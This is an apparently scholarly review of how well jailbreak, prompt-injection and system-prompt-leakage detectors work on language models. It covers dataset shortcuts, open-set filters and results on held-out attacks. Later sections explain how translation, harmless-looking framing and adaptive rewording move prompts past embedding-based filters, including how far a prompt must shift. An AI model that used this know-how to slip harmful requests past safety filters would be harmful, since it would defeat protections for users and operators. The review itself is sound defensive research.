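*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much detectors benefit when their training and test data come from the same datasets. The study pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, ordinary prompts, and indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. The detectors are linear probes, which use logistic regression to classify a language model's internal state when it processes a prompt.

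In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin split the pooled prompts into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, so prompts from the same dataset could appear in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a closely related one, then tested on each dataset in turn after training the probe on all the others. With internal states from Llama 3.1 8B, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on unseen datasets. With three other language models, it fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

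The loss varied a great deal between datasets. On Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attempts, accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included other prompts from the set and 79.4% when it included none. On SafeGuard, which mixes attacks with harmless prompts, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%.

A probe can do well in ordinary cross-validation by recognizing which dataset a prompt comes from, because six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. If all the office emails in the training data come from a harmless collection, the probe can learn that office emails are harmless. This shortcut works on other emails from that collection but fails on an attack hidden in an office email.

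The information needed for this shortcut is easy to find. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal state into many simpler features. This classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. With the raw internal states, which produced the ROC-AUC of 0.912, the dataset classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

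Shortcuts may explain only part of the loss, and Fomin doesn't claim that they explain all of it. Of the 50 most influential features, 14 lost at least half of their weight when a particular dataset was missing, but removing those 14 changed the average ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the internal states that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas it should have risen if those directions had carried only shortcuts. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks.

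Even across five datasets that each contained both attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the test dataset was left out of training.

Fomin also removed whole categories at once, which is closer to a held-out family test, although "jailbreak" is much broader than a single family:

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset removed | Accuracy with the whole category removed |
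|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, most of the loss in accuracy came from leaving the test dataset out of training. Training on other datasets from the same category helped very little and could even hurt. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were left out too. For plain harmful requests, however, the two datasets closely resemble each other, and accuracy fell sharply when both were left out.

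Even within a category, results depended heavily on the dataset. When one dataset was held out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of the plain requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. A detector's result on one held-out dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on others, even in the same category.

### What carries over to distance filters

Fomin ran the same leave-one-dataset-out test on a distance filter. It measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average attack and to the average harmless prompt, using the same internal states as the probe. Overall, it was less accurate than the probe, at 76.0% against 81.8%, but the comparison varied by dataset:

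| Dataset missing from training | Content | Linear probe | Distance to averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 32.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 82.6% | 92.7% |

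The distance filter blocked 3.1% of the prompts in the five harmless datasets, while the probe blocked 6.8%. JDPI also had fewer false alarms and more missed attacks than its classifier, so part of the gap in detection may come from the threshold. Fomin also lists the probe's results at a stricter threshold, where it blocked 3.0% of harmless prompts and caught 63.9% of plain harmful requests and 54.1% of password-extraction attempts. The distance filter caught 70% and 84% of these attacks, respectively.

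The distance filter's main weakness was indirect injection. The probe caught 60.4% of these attacks at the stricter threshold, about twice the distance filter's accuracy on LLMail and BIPIA. An injection may be one sentence in a long email, so the whole text can still be close to ordinary emails. A probe can give more weight to the parts of the internal state that reflect the injected sentence.

This shows that a filter can miss attacks from unseen datasets whether it classifies prompts by a learned boundary or by distance. It doesn't show how many of the misses come from leaving the dataset out, because there is no matching cross-validation result for the distance filter. It also doesn't show how a contrastively trained encoder would do, since Fomin used the model's internal states without adapting them and kept only one average per class.

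Contrastive training could make dataset shortcuts worse. If one collection contains only attacks, the encoder can lower its loss by grouping prompts that share its style. The training would then not help the filter catch new attacks in another style. JDPI's accuracy fell from an average of 90% on familiar datasets to 68% in the ten clean transfers. Each version of JDPI had trained on a single dataset containing both classes, so recognizing the dataset could not have revealed the label. Other differences, such as BeaverTailsQA's labeling rule, must explain much of the fall.

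### Near-perfect results on prompt leakage

Some attackers try to make a model reveal its system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called AdvGuard on four families of these attacks, holding out one family at a time. It caught 99.9% of the test cases from one family and 100% from each of the other three, with no false positives.

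Each test case here was a graph of related queries rather than a single prompt. AdvGuard first checks each query separately. If the query passes, AdvGuard computes its embedding and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough. When a linked group contains at least 30 queries and its total similarity is unusually high, a neural network classifies the group. The network receives the pattern of links and their strengths, but not the words of the queries.

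The task itself probably explains most of the success. All four families have the same goal, and the attacks in the study produce many variations of similar queries. This almost guarantees that a held-out family produces much the same pattern of queries as the families in the training data. AdvGuard looks for exactly this pattern, which a single-prompt jailbreak does not produce.

Nayan and colleagues also ran AdvGuard with only its check of individual queries, which caught 69% of the attack queries in three sets of conversations. Adding the analysis of groups raised that to 100%. In a separate test with more direct attempts to extract a system prompt, the check of individual queries alone caught at least 95%, so its performance depends strongly on how openly the attacker asks. They did not hold out an attack family in either test.

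The held-out test was probably also easier because it used ready-made groups of queries, half of them attacks, rather than individual queries in a mixed stream. When the researchers mixed queries from all four families into streams of harmless queries, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the family and the harmless data. The difference in data more likely explains the better held-out results than unfamiliar families being easier to detect than familiar ones.

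The false positive rate also depends on which harmless queries are in the test. AdvGuard had no false positives in the held-out test, but it blocked 3.4% of harmless queries when the researchers mixed the attacks with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. People often rephrase a question several times, and the resulting group of similar queries can resemble an attack.

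## Is it better to flag prompts that lie far from ordinary ones?

A filter can also store only harmless prompts and flag any prompt too far from all of them. This is the classical open-set rule, and it would catch the harmful request in cipher that the filter with one stored jailbreak missed. But if the only stored prompt is the cake recipe at (−3, 4), the filter also flags a harmless question about tax law at (0, −5), because its distance from the recipe is 1.8.

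A real filter of this kind stores thousands of harmless prompts, some of which may be about taxes. Flagging prompts far from the stored ones works if those cover most of what ordinary users ask and attacks lie outside that range.

### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that ordinary requests occupy a fairly compact region of the embedding space and that attacks usually fall outside it, because an attacker has to use unusual language to get around a model's training. They trained their filter, T3, on about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions for AI assistants, and on no harmful ones.

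T3 uses three general-purpose encoders without training them further. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every harmless reference, just large enough to include that reference's k nearest neighbors among the other references. The balls are therefore smaller where references are closer together.

Suppose k is 1 and an encoder places three references at 0°, 10° and 30°. Their balls reach 10°, 10° and 20° to either side. A new prompt at 15° lies inside two of the balls, and a new prompt at 60° lies outside all three. T3 describes each prompt's position with four numbers:

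| Feature | What it measures | Prompt at 15° | Prompt at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whether any reference's ball contains the prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Density | Number of balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of references | 0.67 | 0 |
| Recall | Share of references inside a ball around the prompt itself | Depends on the batch | Depends on the batch |
| Coverage | Whether that ball contains any reference | Depends on the batch | Depends on the batch |

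The ball around a new prompt is just large enough to include its k nearest neighbors among the other prompts in the same test batch. If the prompt at 60° has a neighbor at 62°, its ball contains no references, so recall and coverage are both 0. If its nearest neighbor is at 95°, the ball has a radius of 35° and contains the reference at 30°, so recall is 0.33 and coverage is 1. The same prompt can therefore look more or less typical depending on which other prompts T3 tests with it. Harmful prompts from a single benchmark probably lie close together, which makes them look less typical than they might in mixed traffic.

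Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with m references and a batch of n new prompts from the same distribution, density averages 1/m and recall averages k/n. Harmful prompts should give different averages if enough of them lie outside the harmless region or in its sparse parts.

Three encoders give twelve numbers per prompt. T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are common among harmless prompts, using either a mixture of bell-shaped distributions or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the harmless data. It gives a prompt a higher score when its combination is less typical.

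### Results on toxic posts and on attacks

The researchers report the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful examples in each benchmark. The table compares the support-vector version of T3 with PolyGuard, an existing safety classifier:

| Harmful examples | T3, ROC-AUC | T3, harmless blocked | PolyGuard, ROC-AUC | PolyGuard, harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.783 | 53.2% |
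| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 0.879 | 22.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.867 | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 0.790 | 72.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.860 | 64.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% | 0.850 | 78.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.807 | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.801 | 87.1% |

T3 did very well on offensive posts. It was much less useful on the six benchmarks of harmful requests and attacks, blocking at least 45% of harmless prompts on all but AdvBench. PolyGuard had a higher ROC-AUC than T3 on four of the six, though it also blocked far too many harmless prompts at this detection rate.

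The paper overstates T3's lead on toxic posts. It compares T3's 3.5% on Davidson with 61.7% for "the best baseline", but its results also include 10.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer. On CivilComments, another set of toxic comments, Perspective API blocked fewer harmless examples than T3 (14.1% versus 17.2%).

A bigger problem is that the harmless examples in these tests come from the same three collections as T3's references, while many of the toxic examples come from social media. T3 could separate the two because tweets differ from instructions to an assistant, without detecting toxicity at all. Testing it on harmless tweets would have shown whether this was happening. Similarly, when a dataset contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, Fomin's probes could classify a prompt by identifying which dataset it came from.

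The same doubt applies to T3's results in other languages. With English references, its ROC-AUC on toxic prompts in 14 languages stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the encoders represent harmful content similarly in every language. But if the harmless examples were all in English, a filter that flagged German prompts for being German would also have done well.

### New is not the same as harmful

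The detector JailDAM did much worse when a test included unfamiliar harmless inputs. JailDAM protects models that take both pictures and text. It learns from harmless examples how to compress and reconstruct an input, and it flags inputs that it reconstructs badly. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* first tested it with harmless inputs from the dataset it had trained on, and then added others from different fields, including questions about medical images:

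| Harmless inputs in the test | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset | 0.913 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| With unfamiliar ones added | 0.706 | 94.5% | 56.9% |

Adding more harmless inputs to a test would lower the share of alarms that are correct, even if JailDAM were just as good at telling them from attacks. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the number of harmless inputs, so the drop in ROC-AUC is better evidence that JailDAM confused unfamiliar harmless inputs with attacks.

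These researchers were proposing a rival method, but they also found that very simple detectors did well on the easier test. One such detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between a model's internal state for a new input and its internal states for 414 harmless examples. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.994 without using any harmful examples. T3's tests on toxic posts and attacks resemble this easier test because their harmless examples also come from a familiar source.

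Ganguly and colleagues did run one test with difficult harmless prompts, using OR-Bench, a collection of safe requests that sound unsafe. The better version of T3 blocked 22.2% of the harmless prompts while catching 95% of the harmful ones. PolyGuard blocked 53.2% of the harmless prompts, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 14.8%. T3's result is respectable, but a prompt can sound alarming and still have a familiar subject and format, so this test only partly addresses the objection.

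Another of their experiments shows how closely the rule can follow subject matter. When the harmless references were mathematics problems, nearly every method could separate them from texts about philosophy, literature or cooking. Even methods that had failed on toxic posts did this almost perfectly. This is ideal for a mathematics tutor that should refuse all other topics, but a general assistant would block recipes until someone added them to the references.

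A filter could avoid some of these false alarms by ignoring a prompt's subject. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) separate a prompt's goal from its framing, the story or argument around it. They trained a small network on a language model's internal states with a contrastive loss. One part of the network learned to group prompts with the same framing and different goals, and another learned to do the reverse. Their detector, FrameShield, stores the framing of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags a new prompt if its framing varies in ways that are rare among them. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of similar harmless prompts should exceed it.

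On eight language models, FrameShield's accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 when it read the last layer, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for JBShield. When the researchers used harmful and harmless prompts to choose the layer, FrameShield's accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. But FrameShield depends on harmful examples more than is apparent from its list of references, because the network also trained on harmful prompts. Its references and the prompts in this test came from the same artificially generated collection, so the results don't show how it would treat unfamiliar harmless framings.

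### Measuring the distance to both sides

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which the JailDAM comparison was meant to support, measures an input's distance to harmful examples as well as harmless ones. An input far from the harmless examples doesn't count as an attack if it is even farther from the harmful ones.

To choose which of the protected model's layers to read, the researchers used pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as a question about sniping deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. The middle layers separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones most clearly. The loss for the small network that compresses the state at that layer has two parts:

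L = αL_dataset + β · max(0, m − ‖μ_harmless − μ_malicious‖)

L_dataset works much like the pairwise contrastive loss, with each dataset as a class. The other term pushes the average harmless example and the average malicious one apart until the distance between them is at least m. The best results came with β about five times α.

RCS scores a prompt by taking its distance to the harmless examples and subtracting its distance to the malicious ones, using either Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors. Suppose an unfamiliar medical question is at distance 10 from the harmless examples and 14 from the malicious ones. Its score is −4, so it passes at a threshold of 0. A filter that flags everything more than 8 from the harmless examples would flag it. An attack at distance 10 from the harmless examples and 6 from the malicious ones scores 4, so RCS flags it.

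The RCS study trained the detectors on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious inputs from six datasets. The test used mostly different datasets and included 150 examples of FigStep, an attack type that the researchers had kept out of training and that presents the harmful request as text in a picture. The table shows the results for the most accurate layer of each model:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs blocked | ROC-AUC |
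|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with a second network for malicious inputs | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| RCS, nearest neighbors, LLaVA | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| RCS, Mahalanobis, LLaVA | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| RCS, nearest neighbors, Qwen | 96.1% | 17.8% | 0.963 |
| RCS, Mahalanobis, Qwen | 98.2% | 24.2% | 0.981 |

Adding malicious examples to JailDAM raised its detection rate by almost 23 points, so the two-sided comparison helped even without RCS's other changes. But the false-positive rate fell by less than three points, and RCS itself still blocked 10% to 24% of harmless inputs. The researchers chose thresholds for balanced accuracy and F1 rather than for a low false-positive rate.

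The false-positive rate also varied between training runs. For the nearest-neighbor version on LLaVA, the standard deviation was 6.1 points over 20 runs, and the best run blocked only 1.7% of harmless inputs. The researchers suspect that 2,000 examples were too few for a network with about a million parameters.

FigStep made up only a sixth of the 900 malicious test inputs, so the overall detection rate is weak evidence of how well the detectors caught it. The same detectors failed on conversations that gradually become malicious until they received examples of such conversations. RCS may therefore recognize some new attack types and miss others completely.

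All of these results come from models that process pictures as well as text, and RCS requires access to a model's internal states. A simple classifier trained instead on embeddings from FLAVA, a separate encoder for pictures and text, had a ROC-AUC of only 0.617. A text filter with its own encoder can use the same two-sided score, but it may not be as accurate.

### Well-separated classes can hide unknown inputs

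RCS trains its network to push groups of examples apart. In a filter that has only harmless references, such training can make unknown inputs harder to detect. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, a study of network traffic, found that removing the training objectives that push classes apart improved the detection of unknown applications. To find out why, the researchers measured class separation in five versions of their encoder, as the average cosine between examples of the same class minus the average between examples of different classes. Separation had a correlation of −0.88 with the ROC-AUC for detecting unknown applications, and the encoder with the highest separation had the lowest ROC-AUC.

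The researchers' geometric explanation is that moving prototypes apart can make the filter accept more unknown inputs. For example, if a filter accepts any input within 15° of one of three prototypes on a circle, prototypes at 0°, 10° and 20° cover everything from −15° to 35°, or 14% of the circle. If training moves them to 0°, 120° and 240°, they cover 25%, so an unknown input at a random angle is nearly twice as likely to be mistaken for a known one. Training can offset this by making each class more compact. If every member of a class lay within 5° of its prototype, the filter could use a limit of 5°, and the three separated prototypes would cover only 8% of the circle.

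The correlations were based on only five encoders and had p-values of about 0.05 to 0.08. The encoders also differed in ways other than separation, so separation may not have caused the difference.

If a filter has only harmless references, wider coverage lets more attacks pass as ordinary prompts. If the references are harmful, wider coverage makes the filter block more prompts, which may include more unfamiliar attacks but also more unfamiliar harmless prompts. The traffic study can't show which effect would be larger, because it didn't divide its unknown applications into harmful and harmless ones.

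T3 avoids this kind of training by leaving its encoders unchanged. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a language model for a particular task broke up its natural clusters of text, so unfamiliar inputs fell in the gaps and were harder to detect. But RCS did worse without its trained network. RCS also compares distances to harmful examples, so it can classify an input near a harmless group as an attack if the input is closer to a harmful group.

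### Attacks that resemble ordinary prompts

Unknown inputs can lie close to known classes even when the encoder has had no extra training. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained an image classifier on 50 types of aircraft and tested it on 50 others. They then looked only at the unknown aircraft that the classifier assigned to a known type with at least 90% confidence. The system accepted 48.4% of these as known with an older encoder and 86.9% with a stronger one, even though accuracy on known aircraft rose from 10.1% to 49.5% with the stronger encoder.

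The two percentages describe different sets of unknown aircraft, because the classifier was confident about different pictures with each encoder. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a better encoder to solve the problem, since an encoder that captures what aircraft have in common may place a new type right next to an old one.

Their alternative accepts the classifier's proposed class only if the image lies close to that class's examples, is clearly closer to them than to any other class, and fits the overall pattern of known images. This reduced the share of confident mistakes on aircraft to 7.1%, but the system also rejected 69.8% of known aircraft. On birds, it accepted 19.8% of the confidently misclassified unknowns and rejected 41.1% of known images. On a large set of everyday objects, those figures were 33.6% and 23.8%. Other methods did worse when adjusted to reject the same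 share of known images. A prompt filter with similar error rates would block between 24% and 70% of familiar harmless prompts.

For text, Ganguly and colleagues report one failure and one success. In the failure, the references were answers that people had preferred in a public dataset, and the supposedly harmful examples were the answers they had rejected. The two answers in a pair sometimes differed by a single word, and their cosine similarity was above 0.95. No method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the references, some of which contained long lists of profanities.

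T3 succeeded against HILL, a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 and blocked 4.4% of harmless prompts when it caught 95% of these attacks. So T3 can flag prompts that look harmless to a person. But HILL's rewriting may leave a recognizable style, and a fair test would need harmless student questions written in the same way. Jailbreaks that move closer to harmless prompts in a model's deeper layers could pose a similar problem for detectors that read internal states.

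### Using unfamiliar prompts to update the filter

An operator can treat unfamiliar prompts as a sign that the filter needs an update, rather than block them all. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its filter is a version of GPT-2, a small language model, that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. The filter flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller of these distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

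They tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The filter flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If only 1% of incoming prompts were jailbreaks, nearly four fifths of the flagged prompts would be ordinary ones.

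Two features of the test probably made detection easier. The filter had learned to recognize unfamiliar inputs using 17,176 jailbreaks, though it had not trained on the ten sets used in the test. It had also learned what ordinary prompts look like from examples of fewer than 100 characters, and many jailbreak templates are much longer. The ordinary test prompts came from the same dataset as the ordinary training prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the filter would flag a long, harmless prompt.

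When the filter finds an unfamiliar prompt, it adjusts a small set of added parameters, using one prompt per update, and leaves the original parameters unchanged. For each attack type, Yang and colleagues started with the same filter and tested it on 50 held-out jailbreaks. The filter reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. Attacks in Base64 and Zulu took longer.

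The filter's performance on the 954 ordinary prompts changed little with the updates. Its F1 stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value and had a median of 85% after the last update. When the researchers adjusted all the filter's parameters instead, the median was 80%.

In another experiment, the researchers updated one filter on all ten attack types in turn. After each round, it caught every test jailbreak of the type it had just been updated on, or 98% on average when they stopped each round early. They conclude that it could still catch the earlier types, but they describe testing it only on the current type after each round. The F1 on ordinary prompts doesn't show whether it could, because those prompts contain no jailbreaks.

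All of these updates used jailbreaks that the filter had correctly flagged. In real use, the filter would also flag unfamiliar harmless prompts, and if it were trained to treat them as unsafe, it would block similar prompts in future. So someone would have to label the flagged prompts before the filter was trained on them, and the harmless ones could then serve as examples of what to let through.

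## What happens when attackers reword prompts to move away from the examples?

When a filter blocks a prompt, the attacker can reword it and try again. A filter that compares prompts with stored examples will let the new version through if its embedding is far enough from the embeddings of those examples.

Attackers paraphrase prompts, translate them into other languages, or present the request as part of something that looks harmless, such as a lesson or a research project. They often do this to get past the protected model's own training, without knowing that a filter exists. In adaptive rewording, the attacker targets the filter itself by submitting a prompt, learning how the filter responded, and revising the prompt.

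### How far a prompt has to move

Suppose a filter uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance and blocks every prompt within 0.50 of a reference example r. An attack x lies 0.30 from r, and the attacker rewrites it as x′. The triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from r:

‖x′ − r‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − r‖

To pass the filter, x′ must be more than 0.50 from r. Since x is 0.30 from r, the rewording has to move the embedding by more than 0.20.

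A move of 0.20 is enough only if the prompt moves directly away from the reference. It has to move √(0.50² − 0.30²) = 0.40 if it goes at right angles to that direction, and 0.80 if it goes straight through the reference and out the other side.

A second reference can force an attacker to move a prompt farther to avoid detection. For example, an attack at 0 on a line is within the 0.50 radius of a reference at −0.30. Moving the attack 0.20 to the right takes it out of that range, but leaves it only 0.20 from a second reference at 0.40. The nearest point outside both ranges is off the line, 0.36 from the attack's starting point. Increasing the radius to 0.60 also helps, since it raises the minimum move for one reference from 0.20 to 0.30, but the filter would then block more harmless prompts.

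Cosine distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Two turns of 45° have a cosine distance of 0.29 each, but together they make a turn of 90°, with a distance of 1. If all embeddings have length 1, the argument still works with Euclidean distance, which is then the square root of twice the cosine distance. A cosine threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a Euclidean radius of about 0.45.

An attacker has to reword a prompt so that it leaves the blocked region and still gets a harmful answer. This is harder than just leaving the region, which an attacker could do by switching to an unrelated, harmless request. Researchers can't tell from distances alone how often a rewording does both, so they have to count how many reworded prompts pass the filter and how many of those still get harmful answers.

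### Paraphrase and translation

There is little direct evidence on ordinary paraphrase. Latent Guard performed well on synonyms, but Liu and colleagues had trained it on pairs of prompts to recognize which words mattered. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) expanded 100 harmful instructions into 800 test prompts by replacing words with synonyms and by translating the instructions into another language and back. However, it reports no separate detection rate for these prompts and leaves paraphrase attacks to future work.

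The evidence on translation is better. Alanova and colleagues translated English prompts from four benchmarks into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using Google Translate and an open translation model called M2M100. The table shows the share of attacks that their filter caught when it blocked at most 1% of harmless prompts:

| Benchmark | English attacks caught | Translated attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
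| Prompts from the dataset that supplied the references | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Attacks in familiar formats | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench (varied harmful requests) | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (varied unsafe content) | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowered detection by 4 to 13 points for attacks in familiar formats. But the differences between benchmarks were far larger, and the filter failed on Aegis 2.0 even on the untranslated prompts. The multilingual encoder seems to have kept most translations fairly close to their originals, which helps detection only if the originals are close to the reference examples.

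Translation quality mattered too. For attacks in familiar formats, the filter caught more of Google's translations than of M2M100's in all three languages, with the largest gap in Chinese (87.7% against 80.1%). M2M100's translations also succeeded more often against Qwen3-4B, one of the protected models. Of 500 attacks, 38 worked in English, 49 in Google's Russian translations and 94 in M2M100's. So rewording that makes an attack harder to detect doesn't necessarily make it less effective. The size of this effect is uncertain because the results for the other two models include identical rows, which suggests a copying error.

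Alanova and colleagues also report that their filter reduced successful attacks on the first benchmark by 96.2% on average. That doesn't fit a filter that catches about a quarter of the attacks. Only eight of the 500 M2M100 Russian prompts sent to Qwen3-4B passed the filter, since the five successful attacks were 62.5% of the harmful prompts that passed. The filter must have used a threshold that blocked far more prompts. Even at a threshold that caught 82% of these Russian attacks, it blocked 44% of harmless prompts. On Aegis 2.0, successful attacks fell by only 18.6% on average.

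### Harmless-looking framing

Reflex-Guard provides a clearer example of how framing can defeat a filter. It turns each prompt into 384 numbers with a small general-purpose encoder, and a trained classifier then scores how likely the prompt is to be harmful. It doesn't measure distance to stored examples, but it depends on the same kind of embedding. Ahmed and colleagues trained it on 13,000 harmful prompts and 13,000 ordinary ones, then tested it on three attack families:

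| Attack | What changes | Prompts | Average score | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds an optimized string of odd characters | 60 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64 | Encodes the request | 100 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack | Places the request in a harmless-looking structure | 60 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

The result for Base64 depends on software that decodes the text before it reaches the encoder. Without that step, the filter caught only 7% of these prompts, and their average score was 0.09. Decoding works well because Base64 is exactly reversible, unlike a paraphrase or a misleading frame.

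At the normal threshold of 0.25, the filter missed every DrAttack prompt. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the harmless frame weakens the harmful signal and moves the embedding to a region between the harmful and harmless clusters. Their encoder averages the vectors of all the tokens (words and parts of words) in a prompt. If a fifth of the tokens carry the harmful request, that request contributes a fifth of the average, though this is a simplification because each token's vector also depends on the words around it. Averaging also explains why the GCG strings did less damage. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these strings add noise with little meaning, so the harmful request still dominates.

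Lowering the threshold to 0.03 may not solve the problem, because Ahmed and colleagues report two results that can't both be right for the same prompts. They report that at 0.03 the filter caught every DrAttack prompt and blocked none of 2,000 harmless ones, whose highest score was 0.027. But they also report a precision of 95.2% at 0.25, so some harmless prompts must have scored above 0.25. If the test contained roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the filter blocked about 5% of the harmless ones at 0.25, and it would block at least as many at 0.03.

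The DrAttack scores are also inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues write that most lie between 0.019 and 0.023, but if so, a threshold of 0.03 would miss most of them. They also chose 0.03 after seeing how these 60 prompts scored, and detection fell to 75% at 0.04 and to zero at 0.07. The results are good evidence that framing can hide an attack from this filter, but they only weakly support lowering the threshold as a fix.

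Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only when a prompt shows signs of this framing, such as a mention of research or education. This would limit the false alarms, but those that remained would mainly affect researchers, teachers and students. An attacker who learned about the rule could also choose a different framing.

### An attacker who can see the score

GuardrailAgent is a filter that combines stored examples with checks by a language model. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, describe how it works:

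1. It compares the prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks and computes a similarity score from the three closest matches. If the score reaches the retrieval threshold, it blocks the prompt.
2. If the prompt passes, a language model compares it with summaries of attack techniques from 30 research papers.
3. If the prompt passes again, the protected model answers it, and GuardrailAgent compares the answer with about 900 stored answers from successful jailbreaks.

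If the last check catches an attack that the first two missed, the system stores the prompt as a new reference. It can also search the web for new jailbreak collections and papers.

When the protected model was ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent's two prompt checks caught 93.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 67.6% for Llama Guard 4, a more recent version of Meta's safety classifier. But many of these attacks were not new, because GuardrailAgent's stored prompts included GCG and PAIR attacks and its summaries covered several other techniques in the test.

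GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts written by a language model. Chang and colleagues give two examples of these false alarms. In both, the blocked prompt matched a stored "jailbreak" that was itself harmless. One of the stored prompts asked for a coding tutor and the other for a travel itinerary. Removing harmless prompts from the stored jailbreaks might therefore prevent some false alarms.

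To test adaptive rewording, Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms. The model had up to 20 rounds for each prompt and stopped as soon as the similarity score fell below the retrieval threshold. The counts for the original prompts in the table are calculated from percentages:

| Result | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fell below the retrieval threshold | Not reported | 232 (16.1%) |
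| Passed both prompt checks | About 99 (6.9%) | 48 (3.3%) |
| Got a harmful answer | About 71 (4.9%) | 20 (1.4%) |

The other 1,208 prompts stayed above the threshold after rewording. The language model's check then caught 184 of the 232 that had fallen below it. Rewording also seems to have made some attacks less effective. Of the reworded prompts that passed both checks, 42% got a harmful answer, compared with 71% of the original prompts that passed. Chang and colleagues suggest that moving away from known jailbreaks may remove features that make a jailbreak work.

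This is encouraging, but the test was much weaker than a determined attacker would be. It changed only individual words, and it stopped at the first version with a low enough similarity score. It didn't check whether that version would get past the language model or still work as an attack. A real attacker could keep rewording the prompt until it did both.

An attacker can also try both the original and the reworded version of each prompt. About 71 of the 1,440 original prompts already worked, so an attacker who tried both versions would succeed with between 71 and 91. The drop from 4.9% to 1.4% therefore doesn't mean the filter is safer against an attacker who can reword prompts.

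Even the 232 escapes may overstate how often rewording moved a prompt below the retrieval threshold, because the roughly 99 original prompts that passed both checks must already have been below it. If they stayed there, synonyms moved at most about 133 prompts across it. The test also made the attack easier by using the exact similarity score after every round, while most users would see only whether the filter had blocked them.

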